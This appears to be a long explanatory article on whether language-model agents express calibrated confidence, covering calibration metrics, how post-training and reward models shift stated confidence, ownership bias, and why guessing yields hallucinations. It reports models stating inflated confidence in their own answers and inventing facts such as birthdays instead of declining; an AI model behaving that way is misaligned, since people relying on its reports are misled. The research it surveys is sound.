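# Do deployed language-model agents express calibrated uncertainty, or are they trained to sound certain?

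## What calibration is and how a model can express confidence

A coding agent is a language model that edits, runs and tests software on someone's behalf. Suppose one tries to fix a bug and reports, "I am 90% sure this fix works." That figure should help the engineer decide whether to accept the change or spend an hour checking it. But the engineer can learn very little from this one outcome about whether 90% was the right figure, because a fix that works may have been a lucky guess, and 90% confidence allows for one failure in ten.

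Stated confidence can be judged over many reports by its *calibration*, the agreement between the confidence attached to a set of claims and the share of those claims that turn out right. The idea comes from statistics and weather forecasting, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. Calibration is only one of the properties the engineer might want that 90% to have, and it is easy to measure one property and then draw conclusions about another.

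### Scoring a hundred reports

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: if a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. Write $c$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated when

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

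for every confidence $p$ that it uses. In words, among the answers it gives at confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. This is a condition on sets of answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, so no individual answer is calibrated or miscalibrated. It also depends on which answers go into the set. An agent could be calibrated on small Python repairs and badly off on a large C++ codebase. And somebody has to settle what "right" means. If "the fix works" means that the existing tests pass, 90% may match the record; if it means that the bug never comes back, the same 90% may be far too high.

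Now take 100 fixes, each reported at 90%, of which 70 work. A calibrated agent would have had 90 successes, so this one is overconfident by 20 points. The standard summary of such gaps is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

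$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. All 100 fixes fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.70 and average confidence 0.90, so the ECE is 0.20.

The *Brier score* is older. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, and lower is better:

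$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Each working fix adds a squared error of $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$, and each failed fix adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total for 70 working fixes and 30 failed ones is 25, so the average over all 100 is 0.25.

Suppose another agent works through the same bugs, also fixes 70, and attaches 70% to every single one. It is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score falls to 0.21. But an engineer who has time to check forty fixes learns nothing from it about which forty to check. What this agent lacks is *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and it has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one carries the higher confidence,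 with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5, whether that confidence is 70% or 90%.

A more useful agent would give higher confidence to the fixes that are more likely to work. Say it gives 90% to 60 of the fixes, of which 54 work, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 work. The total is still 70 working fixes, but checking the 40 doubtful ones would catch 24 of the 30 failures, while checking 40 at random would catch 12 on average. If the agent inflated its confidence from 90% to 99% and from 40% to 90%, it would still rank the fixes in the same order, but the percentages would no longer match how often the fixes work.

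| Agent (70 of 100 fixes work in each case) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sorts: 90% on 60 fixes, 40% on 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Sorts, but inflates to 99% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

The inflating agent and the agent that always gives 90% have the same Brier score to two decimals, but different faults. Anyone with a record of past fixes could correct the inflating agent's numbers by reading "99%" as 90% and "90%" as 40%. They could also correct the other agent's constant 90% to 70%, but they still wouldn't know which fixes to check. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme example of good ranking with bad numbers: a model whose confidence never rises above 0.001 can still have a perfect AUROC.

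The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a decomposition, published by Murphy in 1973, that splits the score into three terms. The first measures miscalibration and raises the score. The second, called resolution, lowers it when the model separates easy cases from hard ones. The third depends only on the overall success rate and is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for every agent in the table. For the agent that always gives 90%, the 20-point gap between confidence and success rate adds 0.04. The sorting agent's resolution subtracts 0.06. The version with inflated confidence has the same resolution, but its miscalibration adds about 0.10.

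Brier's purpose was to find a score that a forecaster could not game. If a fix has a true chance $q$ of working and the agent states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest exactly when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. ECE isn't one, since an agent can drive it to zero by quoting its overall success rate every time. Brier saw the limits of calibration too. He warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones lie near the extremes.

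Published ECE figures also depend on how answers are grouped into confidence bins. If 40 of 50 answers given at 62% confidence are right, and 30 of 50 given at 78% are right, the ECE is 0.18 with bins ten points wide. With bins twenty points wide, both groups fall between 60% and 80%, the calibration errors cancel, and the ECE is 0. ECE can also make a strong model's confidence look more useful than it is, a problem that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) raises. A system that is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% has an ECE of only 0.02, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A low ECE is therefore not very informative without an AUROC or a Brier score.

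### Four channels of confidence

So far, confidence has meant a number. A language model can supply that number, or something a reader will treat as one, in at least four ways.

*Token probabilities* come directly from the way a model produces text. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to a question $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, its probability is the product of these steps:

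$$\Pr(\text{answer} \mid x) = \Pr(y_1 \mid x) \times \Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

One measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the text, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, whatever the answer claims, so researchers often correct for length. Models compute these probabilities for every answer without being prompted for them, but users rarely see them, and companies often withhold them even from developers.

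A *stated number* is a confidence level that the model writes in its output, such as "90%". Any model that writes text can give one, even if its inner workings are secret. But the number can change with how someone phrases the request, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) adds that a score from 0 to 100 is an unnatural way to talk.

A model can express confidence through its *wording*, which people interpret without thinking about it. Hedges such as "I think" or "possibly" make a claim less certain, and strengtheners such as "definitely" make it more certain. These words are imprecise. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge for social reasons, such as when an employee softens a correction to a manager, so a model that learned from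 human text may have learned to use hedges that signal politeness as well as ones that signal doubt.

*Abstention* means declining to answer or writing "I don't know". For an agent, it can also mean stopping to ask. It gives less information than a numerical confidence estimate because it shows only that the model did not go ahead, not what confidence cut-off it used. If the sorting agent above submitted only the fixes it rated at 90%, its success rate would rise from 70% to 90%, but it would discard 16 working fixes along with 24 broken ones. Calibration doesn't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, so someone has to decide.

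These channels can indicate different levels of confidence in the same claim. If a user asks when an obscure bridge opened, a model might answer, "The bridge opened in 1787." The model has not abstained, and its unhedged wording expresses certainty. Yet it may have given 1787 a probability of just 0.40 and spread the rest over other years. If the user then asks how sure it is, the model could write "95%", since that figure is also generated text and nothing forces it to match the earlier probabilities.

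However, a low token probability does not always indicate doubt about a claim. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that token probabilities also measure uncertainty about how to phrase the claim. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2. Each string has a low probability, but together they give the same city a probability of 0.9. In the bridge example, the conflict is real because the competing strings contradict each other.

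In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measure how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence. They have the model answer the same question 20 more times and count the answers that contradict the original. If 12 do, the model's internal confidence is $1 - 12/20 = 0.40$. They compare this with the *decisiveness* of the original answer, which is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. *MetaFaith* (2025) shows a mismatch in an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, which has a decisiveness of 1.0 but an internal confidence of 0.40.

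This comparison tests the wording only against the model's own consistency, so a model that firmly gives the same wrong year for the bridge's opening every time passes. Calibration requires the model's confidence to match how often its answers are correct. A complaint that a model is "overconfident" may refer to either standard, in any of the four channels.

### Errors, lies and a confident tone

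Miscalibration is also different from hallucination. *Hallucination* usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, though some researchers count every factual error. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the word for errors stated without suitable qualification, and would treat an honestly hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the reader to check. Under any of these definitions, a calibrated model can hallucinate, because the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. A model can also be miscalibrated without hallucinating, for example if it answers every question correctly but reports 60% confidence.

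Lying is a different mismatch, between what a speaker holds internally and what it tells others. Lin, Hilton and Evans define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any of it. By that definition, an agent that internally estimates a 90% chance of success and reports 90% is honest even if only 70% of its fixes work. The three also observe that a model could become well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, giving numbers unrelated to its own internal state. A bad calibration score is therefore weak evidence of deception, and a model with a good score may still be deceptive.

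Sounding certain is a matter of tone, and that tone is a fault only when the model's accuracy doesn't support it. If a model gets something right 99 times in 100, an unhedged sentence is the right way to report it, and hedging would make the model less calibrated.

### From text predictor to agent

How a model expresses confidence depends on how its developers trained it, and the training runs in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting *pretrained model*, or base model, continues documents and is not specifically trained to answer questions. The penalty in this stage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so pretraining directly rewards good probabilities over tokens. *Post-training* then turns the base model into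 an assistant, commonly starting with examples of good replies in a chat format. Next comes *preference training*, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Many developers also train with *right-or-wrong rewards* on mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. These rewards depend only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model wrote "certainly" or "perhaps". Neither kind of reward has to include a term for calibration, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is among the papers that find that post-training harms calibration.

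An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. The software around the model, often called the harness, carries out each action and returns the result to the model as text. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as a chain of actions, observations and states of the environment. The coding agent, for example, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failure and edits again. Its 90% confidence refers to the outcome of the whole chain.

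That makes the figure harder to get right, because confidence in each step does not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and each succeeds half the time. An agent that reports 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated on steps, and multiplying its reports gives 25% for the task. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need the same coin to land heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. In a coding run, misreading the bug at the start can spoil every later edit, and separate confidences for each step don't show how closely the failures are linked. Whether agents' forecasts of success are calibrated in practice is therefore a separate question from whether models are calibrated on quiz questions.

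People often conflate four claims about deployed models: that they are miscalibrated, that they sound certain, that they guess when they should abstain, and that they do not know what they know. Any of them could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. Testing the first requires comparing confidence figures with outcomes, and testing the second requires judging the wording of answers. Testing the third requires asking a model questions it cannot answer and counting how often it answers anyway. The fourth is about the *knowledge boundary*, the line between the questions a model can answer reliably and those it cannot, and about whether anything inside the network tracks that line, regardless of what the model outputs.

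Does post-training change the model's information about its own reliability, or only how the model reports it? Do the usual rewards and benchmarks make guessing the best strategy, and can training on honest probabilities restore calibration? Can agents foresee failure before they start a task and recognise it once they have finished? If the reader of "I am 90% sure this fix works" is another agent, which may pass the claim along without the 90%, when should it rely on the number?

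## How post-training changes the confidence a model expresses

The usual explanation for overconfident chatbots is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities.
2. Preference training scores hedged answers lower than unhedged ones.
3. Training moves a model toward whatever scores higher.
4. Deployed models therefore claim more certainty than they should.

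There is decent evidence for all three premises, but it concerns different expressions of confidence. Researchers have mostly measured the calibration of pretrained models using token probabilities, whereas the penalty on hedges applies to wording. Penalizing the phrase "I think" doesn't obviously change the probability a model gives to option B in an exam question, yet the best-known damage to calibration is in those probabilities. Post-training may well affect token probabilities and wording through separate mechanisms.

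### Why predicting text rewards calibration

The logarithmic penalty in pretraining rewards good probabilities over tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why it should also make a model calibrated about the meaning of its answers. Take the questions on which a model puts 70% on its favourite answer, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and suppose the favourite is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would then reduce the penalty: wherever the favourite stands at 70%, lower it to 60% and share out the difference among the other answers in proportion. The average saving per question is

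$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

That reduction in the penalty is small, but pretraining works by finding reductions of this kind. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in the answers it rates most likely matches its accuracy if and only if no rule like this one would lower the penalty.

The theorem doesn't establish that real training finds these improvements. The argument assumes that pretraining finds any improvement a network could easily learn, which is plausible but only partly proved. To shift probability away from "Paris" while producing the first word, the network also needs some internal estimate of how likely its answer is to end up being Paris. It probably has that estimate when the question asks for a capital city, but usually not when the answer depends on twenty lines of algebra it hasn't written yet.

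The experiments fit this account. The team ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, even the smallest. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they were poorly calibrated and underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the measured confidence is 60%, but over many such questions the most common answer is almost always right. Agents typically reason at length before they act, so pretraining gives less reason to expect calibrated confidence from them than from a model answering a trivia question in one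 line.

An earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested pretrained models from the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Across many subjects, the probabilities the models gave the lettered options were a good match for how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but it also depended on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

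The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). Two charts plot the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D against how often that option was right, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. OpenAI described the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions scored about equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams in the same report, so post-training had changed the probabilities without much affecting how many questions the model could answer.

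Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's probabilities appeared very poorly calibrated after RLHF, but that a single correction largely fixed them on three different evaluations, so RLHF may mostly have changed their scale. The correction is a *temperature*, a number $T$ that flattens a model's probabilities when it is above 1. Applying it means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At $T = 2.5$, the value they used, probabilities of 97% and 3% on a two-option question become about 80% and 20%, and the model still favours the same answer. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no single temperature could correct.

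Later calibration methods are more flexible. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that predicts a separate temperature for every token. It reports calibration 10% to 50% better than earlier methods, without losing the performance gains from RLHF. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to correct the post-trained version's confidence without changing the weights. None of these methods could work if post-training had erased the information in the original probabilities.

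### Six models before and after tuning

The GPT-4 charts cover only one model, and the change they show has two possible causes. Post-training changes the network, but it also introduces a *chat template*, the markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Researchers had always tested tuned models with the template and base models without it. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by giving MMLU questions to six open-weight models (models whose developers publish the network for anyone to run) from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. They tested each in three conditions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model (the finished assistant, after all its post-training) without the template, and the instruction-tuned model with it. They measured confidence as the probability of each answer letter and calculated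 the error over all four options, so the figures below can't be compared with those from studies that score only the chosen answer.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
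| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning and the template together raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 69.1%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.066 to 0.167, and its Brier score worsened from 0.171 to 0.201. Averaged over the six models, the weight changes from tuning added 13.1 points to the ECE, and the template added only 2.7 more.

Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for about two fifths of the total rise from tuning, and without it the average rise falls from 13 points to about 9. In all three families, the rise was smaller for the larger model: 2 points against 5 for Llama, 7 against 20 for Qwen, and 12 against 32 for Gemma. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume the 13-point average applies to much larger commercial models.

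### Which part of post-training does the damage

A finished assistant has usually gone through several kinds of training, and they don't all push confidence the same way. Supervised fine-tuning, which has the model imitate example answers, uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. Reinforcement learning pays for good answers instead. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%, and the model gives A with probability $q$. With one point for each right answer, the average reward is

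$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The pretraining penalty, by contrast, is lowest at $q = 0.6$. The reward gives the model a reason to turn a modest lead into near-certainty, and it does so without any bias against hedges.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) at Amazon further trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Its confidence became less reliable with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and with DPO, a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same ordering in three related versions of Mistral 7B, another open model. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one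 with supervised fine-tuning alone did better.

The size of the Amazon improvement is inflated, though, because the training data covered all seven benchmarks in the evaluation and included practice at judging whether an answer was right. Ordinary fine-tuning on chat examples does neither, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that blames instruction tuning and synthetic training data for some of the damage. Still, the result shows that post-training doesn't have to ruin calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the problem to neglect, since training improves what developers measure and developers generally don't measure calibration.

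### Ownership bias

The chat template does much more harm when someone asks a model to rate an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's turn, and kept the wording nearly the same. The models gave higher confidence to answers in the assistant's turn, a tendency the researchers call *ownership bias*.

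The average gap was 16 percentage points when confidence was read from the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it picked a phrase from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The extra confidence did not indicate correctness, and expected calibration error rose by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose confidence rose by 8 to 22 points depending on how it was measured.

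In the multiple-choice version of this test, the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, so many of the answers presented as the models' own were ones they would never have chosen. The bias seems to depend on how the turn is labeled, regardless of who produced the answer. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a language model has no explicit way to tell its own words from a third party's, but the chat template provides one. The four options are mutually exclusive, so coherent confidences would add up to 100%. The totals averaged between about 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

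The cause is less clear. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a tuned model behaves as though it would not have given an answer without good reason. The finding is evidence against another explanation, sycophancy, which is the tendency of chatbots to agree with users. If sycophancy were the main influence, confidence should have been higher for answers from the user.

A simple remedy is to move the answer into the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence. When a coding agent reports 90% confidence in its own fix, that figure is less reliable because the fix sits in the agent's own turn. An engineer could paste the same fix into a new conversation as someone else's work and ask again. The experiments covered only questions with short, checkable answers, so it is unclear whether this helps with software.

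### Raters and reward models mark down hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human comparisons used in preference training to find out why assistants hedge so rarely. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so raters leaned against them. But emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, people chose plain statements over emphatic ones somewhat more often than the reverse.

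A reward model trained on these datasets showed the same order with much wider gaps. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how each reply opened. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The units are arbitrary, but the ranking shows that such a reward model encourages plain statements over both emphatic and hedged ones. "Trained not to sound unsure" is therefore a more exact description of this research than the popular summary, "trained to sound certain."

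The human data are weaker evidence than they look because the differences are small and the chosen and rejected texts also differed in other ways. People tend to hedge when they don't know the answer, so raters may partly have been marking down poor answers that happened to contain hedges. Isolating the effect of hedging requires keeping the answer the same and changing only how confidently it is worded.

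*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on identical answers with different confidence scores attached, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when the answer was bad. This could reflect a bonus for confidence, which would contradict Zhou and colleagues, or a penalty for doubt. The comparison can't separate the two because it had no version without a score, and "2 out of 10" is a very strong hedge.

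The clearest test is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026), which examined five reward models on four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. It compared plain answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The paper accepts that a reward model may prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one. It counts it as a fault when the model ranks a plain wrong answer above either a hedged correct answer or the same wrong answer with a hedge.

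When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points. The smallest drop was for an old model, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, that picked correct answers at about the rate of chance even without hedges. The four newer models all lost more than 22 points. One of them, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, chose the hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on grade-school mathematics, where random choice would give 50%.

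When both answers were wrong, the same model scored the hedged version higher in under 1% of the mathematics cases and 2.4% of the MMLU cases. But a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored hedged wrong answers higher 63% of the time on one set of trivia-style questions, so reward models don't always penalize hedging.

Reward models' aversion to hedged answers also seems to be a shallow reaction to phrasing. Fein and colleagues found a single direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The penalty for hedging, which had averaged 22.6 points, fell to nearly zero in every model and became slightly negative in two. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. If the aversion had been part of how these models judge correctness, removing it should have lowered their accuracy more.

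### From reward scores to what models write

A biased reward model matters only if the assistant picks up the bias. Fein and colleagues didn't train assistants, and they note that the starting model, the training algorithm and the way answers are sampled may also matter. The evidence that assistants pick up such bias is older and comes from smaller models.

Leng and colleagues asked two assistants, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before training and bunched near the top afterwards. They also retrained the reward model to favour low ratings on bad answers, and the resulting assistants were better calibrated. This second experiment is stronger evidence of what raised the ratings than the before-and-after comparison, because it changed the suspected cause, the reward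 model, and kept most other things the same.

Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of three versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The prompts may explain why the RLHF version leaned towards emphasis even though raters don't favour it. Most prompts asked the models to indicate how certain they were, which made it harder to give a plain answer with no marker of confidence, and emphasis scored much better than hedging. Without such a request, the chat models in the study mostly gave plain answers.

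Readers treat those plain answers as confident ones. In another part of the study, 25 people saw only the start of an AI system's reply to a hard question about a capital city, and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones nearly as often. With hedged openings, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Preference training can therefore make an assistant seem certain just by removing hedges, without teaching it to be emphatic.

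The phrases that remained did carry some information. On four-option questions, across nine chat models from 2023, answers with emphatic wording were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Still, a 47% error rate is poor for answers that begin with "I'm confident".

Ulmer and colleagues analysed five commercial systems and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The relationship between how confidently a system worded its answers and whether they were correct ranged from perfect to inverted, and both the subject and the conversation affected it. They also describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which ChatGPT had to identify the sources of news excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its answers and never declined to reply. These figures are consistent with post-training making models sound certain, but they don't show that post-training was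 the cause. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same test on the base version of the model, and there are other reasons a model might answer when in doubt, including benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

### What the comparisons leave open

Little is known about how post-training changed calibration in the leading deployed models, because their developers rarely release base versions. The clean comparisons come from open-weight models, most of them small. The GPT-4 charts are a partial exception, but they cover one model from 2023 and part of one benchmark, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. GPT-5.2 shows ownership bias, but without its base version no one can say how much calibration it lost in post-training.

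Another limitation is the use of multiple-choice questions, which make calibration easy to measure because each answer is a single letter. An agent's work almost never takes that form. Nakkiran and colleagues also found overconfidence in many tuned models on open-ended questions, so the effect isn't limited to multiple choice. But post-training doesn't always make models overconfident, even within one type of task. By the same study's sampling measure, tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder mathematics.

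Another objection is that users don't see token probabilities, so if a tuned model states sensible percentages, changes to the underlying probabilities may not matter much. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this in chat models of the time. Companies withheld the token probabilities, so the paper estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 by this estimate and 0.024 for its stated confidence. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses and a probability for each.

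The pattern did not hold in every case. The first version of Claude did worse on science questions when it stated a single confidence, at 0.265 against 0.216. Llama 2 70B Chat became better calibrated on trivia, but its stated confidence was less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

In a 2026 study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the percentages stated by all six of their models were less well calibrated after tuning. The average ECE rose from 0.39 for the base versions to 0.61 for the tuned versions with the template. This is compatible with the result from Tian and colleagues, who compared stated percentages with token probabilities within the same tuned model. A tuned model's stated percentages can be better calibrated than its token probabilities and still less well calibrated than the percentages its base version would have stated.

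The two studies also scored confidence differently. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's confidence in the answer it gave, whereas the 2026 study scored its confidence in all four options. Suppose a model always gives 80% confidence and answers 75% of questions correctly. Its ECE is 0.05 when only its own answers are scored, but 0.55 when all four options are scored, because only a quarter of the options are correct. Scoring all four options favors token probabilities, because the probabilities of the four letters can't total more than 100%, while a model can state 80% for every option. Even the base models' average of 0.39 is poor, which suggests that their stated percentages were already poorly calibrated before post-training.

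Leng and colleagues came closest to a direct test by scoring the confidence that models stated in their own answers. They applied ordinary preference training to supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Across six sets of questions, accuracy generally rose, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose and AUROC fell. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its fall is the more worrying result for anyone using stated confidence to decide which answers to check, because rescaling inflated scores can't restore a lost ranking.

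## Why scoring only correct answers rewards guessing

Preference training can make an assistant stop hedging, but inventing an answer is a separate problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

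The paper, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, first proves that pretraining leads to some errors of this kind even if the training text contains no errors. It then argues that post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers mostly judge models by tests on which a guess scores better. The proof doesn't cover these incentives, so the argument about them needs separate evidence.

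### Why a pretrained model makes some errors

The proof starts from the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be error-free, and the other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. The task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and as an error otherwise. If this classifier is wrong on a fraction $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then the fraction of errors in the model's own writing satisfies

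$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The classifier can accept false statements or reject true ones, and both imply errors in the model's output. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of the output. Now suppose it rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output also consists of statements at or below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the output in this group, because each has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less, and the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half the test.

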